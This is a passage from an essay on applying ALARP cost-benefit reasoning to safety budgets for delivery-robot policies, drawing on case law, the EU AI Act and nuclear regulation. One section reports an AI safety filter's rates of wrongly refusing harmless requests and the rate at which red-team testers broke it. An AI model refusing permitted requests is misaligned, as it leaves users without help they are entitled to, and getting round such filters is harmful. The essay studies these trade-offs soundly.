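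This benefit exists only if the company would act on a bad result, and it shrinks if the company would soon find out anyway. At a rate of 8, the fleet would have about 67 collisions in its first month instead of 7, and the company could withdraw the policy then. The trial would prevent only that month's collisions, worth about £600 on average, and its ratio would be over 8. Monitoring can therefore replace some testing for pavement robots, but not for a policy that controls a chemical plant, where the first bad result could be a gas release.

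Setting a target for confidence is much harder than increasing confidence. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright show that, in the worst case, an expert who wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 has to be 99.91% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that 95% confidence in a seven-element fragment of an argument required 99.3% confidence in each element, and many of those figures would be experts' subjective judgements. A company that stopped testing when its stated confidence reached 95% could reach that figure by being optimistic. It makes more sense to ask whether the next piece of evidence could change the decision, and whether obtaining it would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it might prevent.

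Further evidence can come from independent review instead of more trials. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) describes a second line of argument in which independent checkers examine the final software and the testing programme, and may run their own statistical tests. If the simulator is flawed, another 1,000 trials in it would add little, but an outside reviewer might quickly find the flaw.

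### What a reviewer should ask to see

- Counts as well as percentages. The 7.56% collision rate in the AMLAS-RL trials can't be a share of 1,000 missions, since that would be 75.6 collisions, and a reviewer should ask which missions it covers.
- A confidence interval for each rate, and the smallest reduction that the test had a good chance of detecting. "No significant difference" means very little after 500 trials.
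- The number of different streets, days and crowds, not just the number of deliveries.
- Results for every seed and every rejected policy, with fresh trials of the one the company chose.
- For any limit on a single trip, the number of trips that broke it and the worst one.
- Real trials paired with simulated ones, for both the old policy and the new.
- Injuries, impact speeds or some other measure of harm that training did not use.
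- The rule for ending the tests, with a date showing that the company wrote it before seeing the results. It should give the price of the next test, the decision that test could change, and the value of *g*.
- A list of the steps whose benefit was too small to measure, and what the company did about each. If it refused one for lack of proof, the reviewer should ask what adopting it without proof would have involved.

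## When an approved budget has to be tightened

A budget that passed the ALARP test when the company approved it can fail a year later, even if the robots behave as they did before, because the risk that a further safety measure would remove and the sacrifice it would require can both change.

HSE says good practice may change because new technology controls a risk better, an existing control becomes cheaper, people learn more about a hazard, or they stop accepting the level of risk that the old practice left. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009), a guide to ageing industrial control systems, describes modern standards as a more effective benchmark than whatever existed when engineers installed the older equipment.

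HSE expects duty-holders to notice such changes themselves. Its note for major-hazard inspectors, now withdrawn, described a "continuing duty" to review risks and possible measures as technology and knowledge advance. Bampton (2025) still used the same wording in slides on ALARP that October. Some laws tie their requirements directly to the state of the art, but under ALARP someone has to redo the comparison.

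### New and existing installations

The designers of a new installation have to meet current good practice and then look for any further measures that are reasonably practicable. The owner of an existing installation has to compare it with current good practice and, starting from the present situation, upgrade it where that is reasonably practicable. If a standards body raises a standard, the owner has to check whether the old installation can meet the new version. When a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, HSE still expects the owner to consider partial solutions.

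HSE accepts that an old plant may end up riskier than a new one of the same kind. It gives four possible reasons: a measure may be hard to fit afterwards, fitting it may cost more than designing it in, the work of fitting it may be dangerous, and the plant may not have long left to run.

Suppose a softer bumper would prevent £1,500 of harm a year across a fleet of 200 delivery robots. Fitting it to 200 new robots that will last five years costs £10 each, or £2,000, and prevents £7,500 of harm, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.27. Fitting it to 200 old robots with one year left costs £50 each, or £10,000, and prevents £1,500 of harm, a ratio of 6.7. With a disproportion factor (*g*) of 3, the company has to put the bumper on the new robots but can leave the old ones as they are.

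### Baker v Quantum Clothing

*Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court case in which Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test, was mainly about when an old limit stops being good enough. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over an eight-hour day. A government code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90. Sound energy doubles with every three decibels, so she was exposed to roughly a third of what the code allowed, but she still lost some hearing.

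The code included a warning that its limit would not protect everyone, and the risk rose smoothly with the noise. Lord Mance cited statistics for people who reach 60 after 40 years of exposure. Their extra risk of a certain level of hearing loss was about 4% at 84 decibels, 5% at 85 and 6% at 86. There is no obvious place to draw a line in these figures, or in the collision rates of a robot trained under a series of budgets.

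The majority held that an average employer could reasonably rely on the limit in the code, which was clear official guidance, until the late 1980s, when a government consultation made the terms of a new European directive widely known. The directive required employers to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels. The Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that employers should have two more years to act, so average employers became liable from 1 January 1990. The Court of Appeal had put the date under the Factories Act at January 1978.

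Two larger employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, were liable from the start of 1985, five years before the others, although all of them had the same code to follow. The trial judge found that by early 1983 both understood the risk below 90 decibels well enough that they had to act. In the first half of that year, Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for everyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. A Pretty Polly memorandum from December 1982 included a table in which 10% of workers had hearing damage after 40 years at 85 decibels.

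The judges split three to two on the appeal as a whole. The two dissenters would have made all the employers liable from the late 1970s, because the information was available by then and ear protectors were not inordinately expensive. Lord Mance, in the majority, objected to the earlier date for Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. He thought they had no information that other employers lacked, and had only taken a stricter view of it. Lord Dyson replied that their realising the code's limit was no longer acceptable was enough, and the earlier date stood.

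### When a developer knows more than the published standard

Lord Mance's objection does little to help a developer with its own research. He accepted that an employer should do more if its extra resources or diligence produce "relevant fresh knowledge", and unpublished test results can easily count as such knowledge.

Suppose a trade body recommends that pavement robots keep 50 centimetres from pedestrians. One developer finds in private tests that, at this distance, its robots often knock into people with walking frames, who sway as they turn. Other operators could probably follow the recommendation for now, but the developer probably couldn't, at least once its own staff had concluded that the distance was too short.

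A company isn't in this position just because it knows a debate exists. The Court of Appeal treated Quantum like Courtaulds because a risk manager in the Quantum group had heard about an earlier European proposal for an 85-decibel limit. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the trial judge had found that Quantum's management understood no more than most employers did. By the same reasoning, a company doesn't have to adopt a safer training method as soon as one of its engineers skims a rival's paper about it. A sweep of the company's own budgets, with a memo recommending a tighter one, is much more like the evidence against Courtaulds.

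Companies may avoid doing research if knowing more can count against them. The trial judge admitted that it was not attractive for employers who took noise seriously to be worse off than those who remained ignorant. But ignorance is a poor defence, because under the older cases that the Supreme Court followed, an employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. Lord Dyson also gave examples of when following a code might not protect an employer, including when the code has fallen behind the science or an industry has lobbied to weaken it.

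A company that trains policies has even less to gain from not looking for evidence that its budget should be tightened. It rarely has an official code to rely on, and a budget it chose for itself is no substitute. Its training logs will also contain such evidence whether or not it wants them to. If they show that a tighter budget halved collisions in testing, the company will struggle to explain after an injury why nobody read them.

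The courts allowed employers two years to set up a noise protection programme and to inform and instruct the workforce. Lord Mance thought that Courtaulds, which had finished its noise surveys by 1984, would have needed nine months at most if the later date had applied to it. A developer that has already trained and tested a safer policy has done most of the equivalent work, so it might struggle to justify even nine months.

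*Baker* is a limited guide. The claims were for compensation under negligence and the Factories Act 1961, rather than the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The majority also decided that the factory had been safe by the standards of the time, so they didn't strictly need to decide what was reasonably practicable, though they said that the knowledge and standards of the time matter to that question too.

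### Whether an updated policy is new

HSE's guidance on new and existing plant dates from the early 2000s and doesn't cover machines whose behaviour can change quickly. The closest parallel is its design guidance, in which HSE groups significant modifications of major-hazard sites with new facilities and expects both to match the best existing installations. A retrained policy may act differently in every situation the robot meets, so it seems to count as a significant modification, though the robot's motors, brakes and sensors are still existing equipment.

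It therefore makes sense to treat the policy as new each time it is retrained, and the robot as existing. Most of HSE's reasons for being less strict about old plant don't apply to the policy. The company can send a retrained policy to the whole fleet in an evening, and a five-year-old robot can often run the same policy as a new one.

However, an update brings sacrifices and risks that a new bumper doesn't. The company has to test the whole policy again, because training that improves one behaviour can damage another. Old faults can also come back. Suppose that in March engineers corrected the robots' habit of pulling out from behind bus shelters. The policy they train in June may have the same habit, because nothing in the new training run preserved the correction. The company should keep a test for every fault it has corrected and run all of these tests on each new policy. It should also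 keep the previous policy ready to reinstall.

The grocery robot company had settled on a budget of 5 seconds near people per delivery, because tightening it to 2 seconds would have cost £1.12 million a year to prevent £96,000 of harm. Suppose a better training algorithm reduces that sacrifice to £250,000 a year, because the robots learn to give people space without making as many deliveries late.

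| | Sacrifice a year | Benefit a year | Ratio | Required at *g* = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | £1,120,000 | £96,000 | 11.7 | No |
| Better algorithm, new fleet | £250,000 | £96,000 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Better algorithm, existing fleet | £310,000 | £96,000 | 3.2 | No |

Suppose the existing fleet includes robots with two older types of sensor, and the company has to check every quarterly update on both. This re-verification adds £15,000 a quarter, or £60,000 a year. A new fleet doesn't have this extra cost, because it has one type of sensor and needs a full set of tests before launch whichever budget it uses.

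But the case for keeping the existing fleet at 5 seconds is weak. In its withdrawn note, HSE told major-hazard inspectors to consider how uncertain such calculations are, and this ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by only 8%. If the average harm from a collision were just over £21,500 instead of £20,000, the existing fleet would have to tighten too. It would also have to tighten if the company would have run most of those tests anyway, because the company can count only the cost of the extra ones. Since HSE expects partial solutions, the company should at least consider the 2-second budget for any robots that already have the newer sensors.

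### A filter that became much cheaper in a year

The fall in sacrifice from £1.12 million to £250,000 is invented, but larger falls do happen. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published figures for two versions of a safety filter meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filter uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a particular kind of content. Like a filter on a robot, it uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless things.

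*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of requests in ordinary use. This improved on a prototype that, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had high rates of both refusals and added computing. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%.

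| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts to break it | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Wrong refusals fell from about 3,800 to 500 per million ordinary requests. The sacrifice didn't fall steadily, because an intermediate design that was about twice as hard to break as the first version needed 50% more computing. The developers then added a first check that used little computing and ran on all conversations, so that only suspicious ones went on to the more intensive check. In the final version, the first check reuses calculations the model has already made, so it needs almost no extra computing.

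Suppose another developer had considered a filter like this in 2025 and rejected it because the sacrifice was 20 times the benefit. The same changes would cut that ratio to about 0.8 if the sacrifice was all computing, or about 2.6 if it was all wrongly refused requests. Both ratios are below 3, so at *g* = 3 the developer could no longer reject the filter, provided it could get the same results.

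A company that rents a model from another developer may be unable to build the almost free check, because the check requires access to the model's internal calculations. A measure can therefore become reasonably practicable for the company that trains a model well before it does for that company's customers.

The evidence that the new design requires less sacrifice is stronger than the evidence that it is safer. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 1 in 198,000 attempts on the new design. At the old rate, they would have expected to find between three and four in the second test. They would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The testers and their methods also differed somewhat between the tests. But a large fall in sacrifice is enough to reopen an ALARP decision even if the filter is no safer.

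The developer should also reconsider how strict the filter ought to be. A developer that accepted 0.38% wrong refusals in 2025 has shown that it could tolerate that rate. When a better design lowers the rate to 0.05%, the developer can keep the full reduction or give up some of it for a stricter threshold. ALARP doesn't require it to return to 0.38%, because a stricter threshold might now catch very little more. But the developer does have to measure what the next step in strictness would catch, and adopt that step unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate.

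### Removing or loosening a measure

It seems fair that new facts should be able to loosen a budget as well as tighten one. HSE's general guidelines allow a duty-holder to relax a control when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains ALARP. HSE was stricter in its withdrawn note for major-hazard inspectors, where it called relaxation "exceptional" and gave two examples: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk.

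Engineers use "reverse ALARP" to mean the argument that a company may remove a measure because the saving is large compared with the added risk. In the offshore industry, OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022) have a section on avoiding it. UKOPA (2025), which represents pipeline operators, similarly rules out using cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing standards and good practice.

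The arithmetic alone favours keeping a measure that is already in place. The stricter filter on the delivery robots involved a first-year sacrifice of £6,750, which was 2.4 times the £2,800 of harm from the 14 collisions it prevented. The company spent £2,650 of that sacrifice on the sweep and the tests, and can't get it back by removing the filter. Removal would save £4,100 a year in late parcels and rescue trips, net of repairs, which is 1.5 times the harm that would return. But the company would also have to spend £2,600 testing the robots again without the filter, so it would save only £1,500 in the first year, which is less than the harm.

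A clean record is a poor reason to loosen safeguards. If nobody has had a collision outside a school since the company rerouted its robots, the new route may be the reason. Returning to the old route would make sense if the school had closed, since far fewer people would be at risk there. A filter that hasn't blocked anything for six months may be unnecessary because the policy has improved, or it may still be needed for a rare event such as a dirty lens. Tests with the filter off can show whether it is still needed.

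If a company resisted loosening so strongly that every strict threshold became permanent, engineers would be reluctant to try one, even for settings that can be changed in minutes. The company can reduce this reluctance by labelling a setting as a trial before it starts, with an end date and the results that would justify keeping it. The trial should begin from a setting that the company has already shown to be ALARP, so that going back doesn't leave people with less protection than the law requires.

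Replacing a measure with a better one is different from removing it. Anthropic's second filter replaced the separate checks on requests and replies with one that reads them together. Testers found the new design harder to break, even though it had one fewer check. The company should therefore approve a level of risk and the evidence for it, as well as the filter's setting. A new filter set to 3% may protect people better than an old one set to 2% if its estimates of danger are more accurate.

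If an update goes wrong and the company reinstalls the previous policy, it temporarily loosens its budget. That is usually right in an emergency, but the company should record it as a relaxation and set an end date. Otherwise, the fleet could stay on the old budget for months because nobody made a decision.

### A review procedure

In HSE's framework, a risk is tolerable partly because duty-holders periodically review whether new knowledge or techniques call for further controls. HSE is unlikely to prompt a robot company to do this. HSE (2026) noted in the minutes of a January board meeting that the law leaves duty-holders to identify and manage workplace risks, including those from AI. The company should therefore choose its own triggers for review when it approves the budget.

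| Trigger | Example for the grocery robots |
|---|---|
| Time | Every retraining, and at least every six months |
| Sacrifice | The next tighter budget would take less than £288,000 a year |
| Knowledge | An injury, a surprising internal test, a published method or new HSE guidance |
| Exposure | A new city, a larger fleet or a busier cycle lane |
| Loosening | Any proposal to relax, replace or switch off a measure |

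The £288,000 is three times the £96,000 benefit of going from 5 seconds to 2. For the existing fleet, where re-verification is an added cost, the figure is £228,000. If the company works these figures out in advance, an engineer who reads about a better algorithm can quickly tell whether it is worth raising. The company should recalculate the figures whenever the number of collisions or the value it puts on harm changes.

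The engineers who train the policy are best placed to prepare the figures, but someone else should check them too. That person needs to understand the tests and shouldn't have a bonus that depends on deliveries. A manager with the power to change the budget then makes the decision. If the proposal is to loosen a measure, or if the risk is close to the unacceptable region, the company should also consult somebody from outside.

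Research results need to reach the checker. At Pretty Polly, the table of hearing damage came from the department that studied working methods, but the court treated the knowledge as the company's. At a robot company, the equivalent might be a slide, shown in a research meeting, about a budget that nobody plans to use. Researchers should report any result that suggests more harm than the approved budget assumed, or a less burdensome way to reduce it, even if they aren't sure of the result.

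The record of each review should be short enough that people will write it. It should give the date, the trigger, the current setting and the measured risk. It should then give the next tighter step with its sacrifice, benefit and ratio, the value of *g*, and the change that would reverse the decision. For an update, it should also list the old faults the company tested for again and any that came back.

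If the decision is to tighten, the record also needs a deadline and the name of the person responsible for meeting it. *Baker* allowed employers time to act, but a company that knows about a risk and has a remedy ready shouldn't expect much time. If the safer policy will take two months to verify, the record should include what the robots will do in the meantime, such as drive more slowly on the busiest cycle lanes.

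## Rules that tighten automatically and what they have done

Under ALARP, a budget tightens only when somebody compares the sacrifice with the benefit again, and that person usually works for the company that would bear the sacrifice. Some laws instead tie the duty to what is technically possible, so it becomes stricter as technology improves, whether or not the company looks for improvements. A rule that can tighten but not loosen is called a ratchet. The European Union has long used rules of roughly this kind for medical devices and factory emissions, and its AI Act contains a version.

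### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on developers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Under the current text of the duty to manage risk, given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. They must then add controls for risks they can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

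Taken literally, technical feasibility is a far stricter test than ALARP. If each extra £3,000 night of training for the delivery robots prevents half as many collisions as the one before, the tenth night brings a benefit of about £4 a year, and its ratio of sacrifice to benefit is 768. ALARP would not require that night, but a literal feasibility test would, because the tenth night is as feasible as the first.

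Other parts of Article 9 count against such a literal reading. The article covers only risks that developers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or by providing technical information, and it calls for an appropriate balance in meeting its requirements. Developers must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define beforehand. A cost budget could be one of these thresholds, but the Act does not specify its size.

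The duty in Article 9 can tighten over time because Article 8 requires developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies the same idea to the choice of risk-management measures. A safety filter that only one laboratory could build in 2025 may be ordinary engineering by 2028, and a developer who left it out would then need a good explanation.

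These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, set these dates in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market by its date will generally have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it later. Although the rule is meant to follow the state of the art, a developer could therefore launch in November 2027 and avoid the new duties for years by making no substantial changes.

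If the company sold the robots in the EU, their collision avoidance would come under a different law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved the technical requirements for AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI requirements into that regulation, and they must reflect those in the AI Act.

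### "As far as possible" in medical-device law

The first draft of Article 9, from 2021, required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from medical-device law. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the current law on medical devices, defines it as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer may therefore reject a measure that would make the device less useful to patients. For example, lowering the power of an electrosurgical unit might make it safer, but below a certain power it no longer works.

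The definition does not mention money. Suppose the makers of a sepsis policy could prevent sudden dose changes in either of two ways. A heavy penalty in training would make treatment worse overall, so they could refuse it. Collecting better training data would harm nobody but cost £2 million, for a benefit worth £50,000. They could refuse that too under ALARP, because the cost is 40 times the benefit, but the medical-device test would not let them refuse it on expense alone.

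*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the European Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard, ISO 14971, that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. The European edition then ruled out economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that the change left manufacturers unsure when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep any analysis of economic impact in a separate document, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino interpret as advice to conceal it. In practice, certifiers now accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible.

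### Who sets the state of the art

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, expected the same thing to happen with AI. They argued that because a developer can always add one more safety measure, "as far as possible" gives no stopping point, so developers would stop at the state of the art. But nobody had clearly defined the state of the art. The European Commission's draft definition referred to a developed stage of technical capability, not necessarily the latest research, and did not settle whether technical standards should follow that capability or determine it.

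Standards writers, and the large companies whose practice they look to, would then decide how much risk the public bears. In January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to compete with OpenAI. If Google's practice counts as the state of the art, a commercial decision by Google could lower the requirement for everyone without any change in the law, even though the rule was designed to tighten.

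Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have developers weigh costs and benefits openly, and they suggest ALARP as a compromise between the drafts. ALARP favours safety because developers may forgo a risk reduction only when its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits, and the disproportion factor can rise with the risk. They think this suits AI, where some harms are unlikely but very serious. They also want a regulator with political legitimacy to give guidance, and the people affected to have a say.

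There is a good case against them, and they make much of it themselves. By flatly ordering companies to go as far as possible, a regulator shows careless ones that it won't tolerate them. Weighing costs and benefits involves uncertain values, and a developer saves money by resolving each doubt in its own favour. The delivery company, for example, decides for itself that a late parcel costs it £5, which gives the move from policy X to policy Y a ratio of 1.7. If it used £15, the ratio would be 5, and at *g* = 3 it could refuse to prevent 30 collisions a year.

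Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that developers will make these judgements under any rule, and that it is better to have them in the open. The medical-device history supports this, although the evidence is complaints and advice, not a comparison of injuries before and after the change. ALARP is also vulnerable to the Google problem, because it too starts from good practice, which an industry can let decline. But a company that copied a careless leader would still have to explain why it shouldn't do more.

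The final text took some of what they wanted:

| Point | Commission draft (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk by design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | In as far as technically feasible |
| Remaining risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
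| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |
| State of the art | In Article 9 | In Article 9 | In Article 8 and a recital |

The Council, which represents the member states, introduced the limit to risks that developers may reasonably mitigate. The adopted text therefore avoids a phrase that has historically been interpreted strictly, but it doesn't include ALARP or any other rule for when to stop reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought that "technically feasible" would be workable only if other parts of the article softened it, and the final version has fewer such provisions than Parliament proposed. Legal scholars still disagree about what developers may weigh. Some read "acceptable" as allowing cost-benefit analysis, while *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit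 analysis.

### Best available techniques

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 is a much clearer example of a rule that tightens automatically. It covers large installations such as power stations and steelworks, whose permits must be based on the best available techniques. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment, and "available" means that the industry can use the technique under economically and technically viable conditions. Cost therefore counts, but mainly the cost to the industry as a whole rather than to each plant.

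The requirement tightens in a cycle:

1. The European Commission gathers emissions data from working plants and discusses them with governments, industry and environmental groups.
2. It publishes binding conclusions, which include the range of emissions that plants achieve with the best available techniques.
3. Authorities have four years to update the permits of the plants concerned, and the plants must comply by then.
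4. The Commission aims to review the underlying reference document within eight years.

A plant can get an exemption if its location or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit. This test is close to ALARP, which requires the cost to be grossly disproportionate.

For large existing coal plants, the conclusions published in 2017 lowered the top of the range for nitrogen oxides to 150 milligrams per cubic metre as a yearly average, compared with the Directive's general limit of 200. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and dust from large combustion plants in the EU have fallen by more than 80% since 2004. Automatic tightening caused only part of that fall, because older fixed limits and the closure of coal plants also contributed.

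The cycle would be far too slow for trained policies. A technique that just misses one review may wait eight years for the next and four more for the permits, and a company that retrains every quarter would deploy 48 policies in those 12 years. Anthropic's safety filter came to need far less compute in about a year. But two features of the cycle are worth copying: the limits are based on what working plants achieve rather than on one laboratory's best result, and a plant with unusual difficulties can argue for an exemption.

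### Radiation and the cost of going lower

Radiation protection has a rule that sounds almost the same as ALARP, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. Regulators combine ALARA with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Under this assumption, every further reduction has some benefit, as another night of training does while the policy is still improving.

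Radiation doses have fallen substantially under this rule. At American nuclear power plants, the combined dose to workers averaged almost 800 person-rem per reactor in 1980 and less than 100 by the late 2010s. (A person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person.) The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission values avoiding a person-rem at about $5,200, so a reduction of 700 is worth about $3.6 million a year for each reactor. Better equipment and shorter shutdowns would have achieved some of that reduction without the rule.

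Critics think the rule has also made nuclear power needlessly expensive. Jack Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) argues that regulators treat a measure as reasonable if the industry can afford it. Any saving then lets them demand another safety measure, so nuclear power can never become much cheaper than its competitors. American construction costs did rise several-fold from the late 1960s. But ALARA can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea follows the same international principle, and *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that its costs fell.

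ALARP as HSE describes it is less open to Devanney's objection, because ability to pay doesn't count. With a budget of 5 seconds near people per delivery, the grocery robots still cause £160,000 of harm a year. At *g* = 3, ALARP can't require the company to sacrifice more than £480,000 a year for all further reductions together, however rich the company becomes, whereas a rule based on what is feasible or affordable has no such limit.

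### Britain and America reconsider

Britain's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* makes a similar complaint about how ALARP is applied. It calls the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and lists overly conservative and costly decisions by regulators among the causes. John Fingleton, the economist who led the review, blames a system that punishes failure but can't reward success. The review also blames the industry, where near-monopolies have little financial reason to challenge disproportionate demands. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one of its proposals is that the government issue statutory directions to regulators on how to interpret ALARP.

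The government's response, *Building our nuclear nation*, blames a target in ONR's guidance for expensive upgrades with no health benefits. The target for the public's dose from a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, so the target is less than three days' worth of ordinary exposure.

The comparison doesn't show whether an upgrade is worthwhile. On the linear model, with a risk of about 5% per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts carries a one in a million chance of fatal cancer, which is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. Suppose an upgrade would halve the annual dose to each of 10,000 people, from 0.04 to 0.02 millisieverts. It would prevent 0.01 deaths a year, worth about £27,000 at HSE's doubled 2003 value for cancer. At *g* = 2, the operator could refuse to spend more than about £53,000 a year on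 it.

ALARP would therefore already rule out a multimillion-pound upgrade of this kind. The problem arises when people treat the target as a requirement and skip the comparison. Calling the benefit zero is also inaccurate under the linear model, which the government intends to keep, because that model implies a very small benefit.

The government promised not to change the legal dose limits. It planned to finalise its legal definition of gross disproportion by the end of 2026 and expected revised regulatory guidance in December, though its work on defining risk was already running late. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) discusses how much the wider reforms might weaken regulatory independence. When the review came out, Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expected its recommendation on gross disproportion to have important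 consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to issue final revised rules within 18 months. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy moved to drop ALARA from its directives. Rules that tighten automatically can lose political support if they are too strict for too long, and governments may then discard useful protections along with wasteful ones.

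### Three designs for a trained policy's budget

The grocery robot company could fix its budget for each version of the policy, review it at set dates and after certain events, or tie it to the best published result. Suppose a version stays in service for two years, with quarterly updates trained to the same budget of 5 seconds. After three months, a better training algorithm appears. It reduces the yearly sacrifice of cutting the budget to 2 seconds from £1.12 million to £250,000. The benefit of that cut is £96,000.

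If the budget is fixed for a version, the company keeps 5 seconds until the two years are up. Its test evidence stays relevant, its insurer knows what to expect, and it avoids the new faults that changing the budget might introduce. Its engineers also have good reason to look for better algorithms, because the company can keep any saving. But a cheap reduction may go unused for a long time. Over the remaining 21 months, the 2-second budget would have prevented about eight collisions at a ratio of 2.6, which the company had no right to refuse at *g* = 3. A fixed budget also tempts a company to describe a major redesign as a minor update, much as the EU's rule on substantial modification does.

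**Reviewed at dates and triggers.** With a review every six months and two months to train and test the new policy, the robots would switch to 2 seconds in month 8. The five-month delay would lead to two collisions. With a trigger for any method that reduced the sacrifice below £288,000, the company could switch in month 5, and the delay would lead to less than one collision. The weakness is that the company still does its own calculations, and a manager who doesn't want a tighter budget can discourage the research that would justify it. *Baker* reduces this temptation only partly, since a court has to find out what the company knew or should have known.

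**Pegged to the best published result.** Supporters of a peg can fairly say that it takes the decision away from the company that would bear the sacrifice. If robots in Leeds can operate with 2 seconds, cyclists in Bristol deserve the same. An inspector can also check a published number far more easily than a company's estimate of its own losses, and slow companies get a deadline they can't dispute.

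However, a peg does not account for sacrifice. If a rival had published a figure of 2 seconds when the better algorithm had not yet appeared, the company would have had to accept a step with a ratio of 11.7, which would be grossly disproportionate even at *g* = 10.

Published results may also not be comparable. A rival that reports 3 seconds close to people per delivery looks safer than one that reports 5, but if its deliveries last 10 minutes rather than 20, its robots spend more of each minute close to people. Wide paths, quiet hours and a less sensitive camera would also improve the figure without making anyone safer.

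A limit pegged to the best published result would keep tightening by chance alone. Suppose 20 operators all have a true average of 5 seconds, and each measures it with a standard error of half a second. The best published result will typically be about 4.1 seconds. After 100 such results it will be about 3.7, although nobody has improved. If the limit can't loosen, every operator is held to the luckiest measurement. For the grocery company, even going from 5 seconds to 4 would cost £160,000 a year to prevent £32,000 of harm.

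Gaming is a worse problem, because a peg spreads it. A robot that passes people twice as fast cuts the time it loses to safety from 5 seconds to 2.5, but any impact has four times the energy. Under a fixed budget, this harms only the people near one company's robots, but a peg makes the gamed figure the target for every other company, so an honest operator has to copy the trick or lose deliveries.

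| | Fixed for a version | Reviewed at dates and triggers | Pegged to the best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | Little until the next version | Most of what ALARP requires, after a short delay | Potentially the most, if the published results are real |
| Incentives | Rewards cheaper methods, but not lower risk | Some reason to avoid or bury awkward findings | Leaders may publish to burden rivals, while others keep quiet |
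| Predictability | High | Dates are known, outcomes are not | Low, because rivals decide |
| Need for comparable benchmarks | None | Modest | Very high |
| Danger from gaming | Limited to one company | Limited, if the reviewer also checks injuries | Spreads to every company |

An exemption for gross disproportion would remove the worst demands of a peg to the best result. The company would then have to match that result or show why it shouldn't, which is nearly what ALARP already requires. The peg would still be useful because it would force the company to reassess its own measures when somebody else does better.

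The grocery company can get that from a reviewed budget by making published results one of the triggers for review. If at least two operators report less than 5 seconds on similar routes and publish their speeds and injuries, the company would have a month to repeat its comparison. It would then tighten the budget, or record why the results don't apply or why the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Someone outside the company should check any refusal to tighten it, starting with the £5 the company claims to lose on each late delivery.
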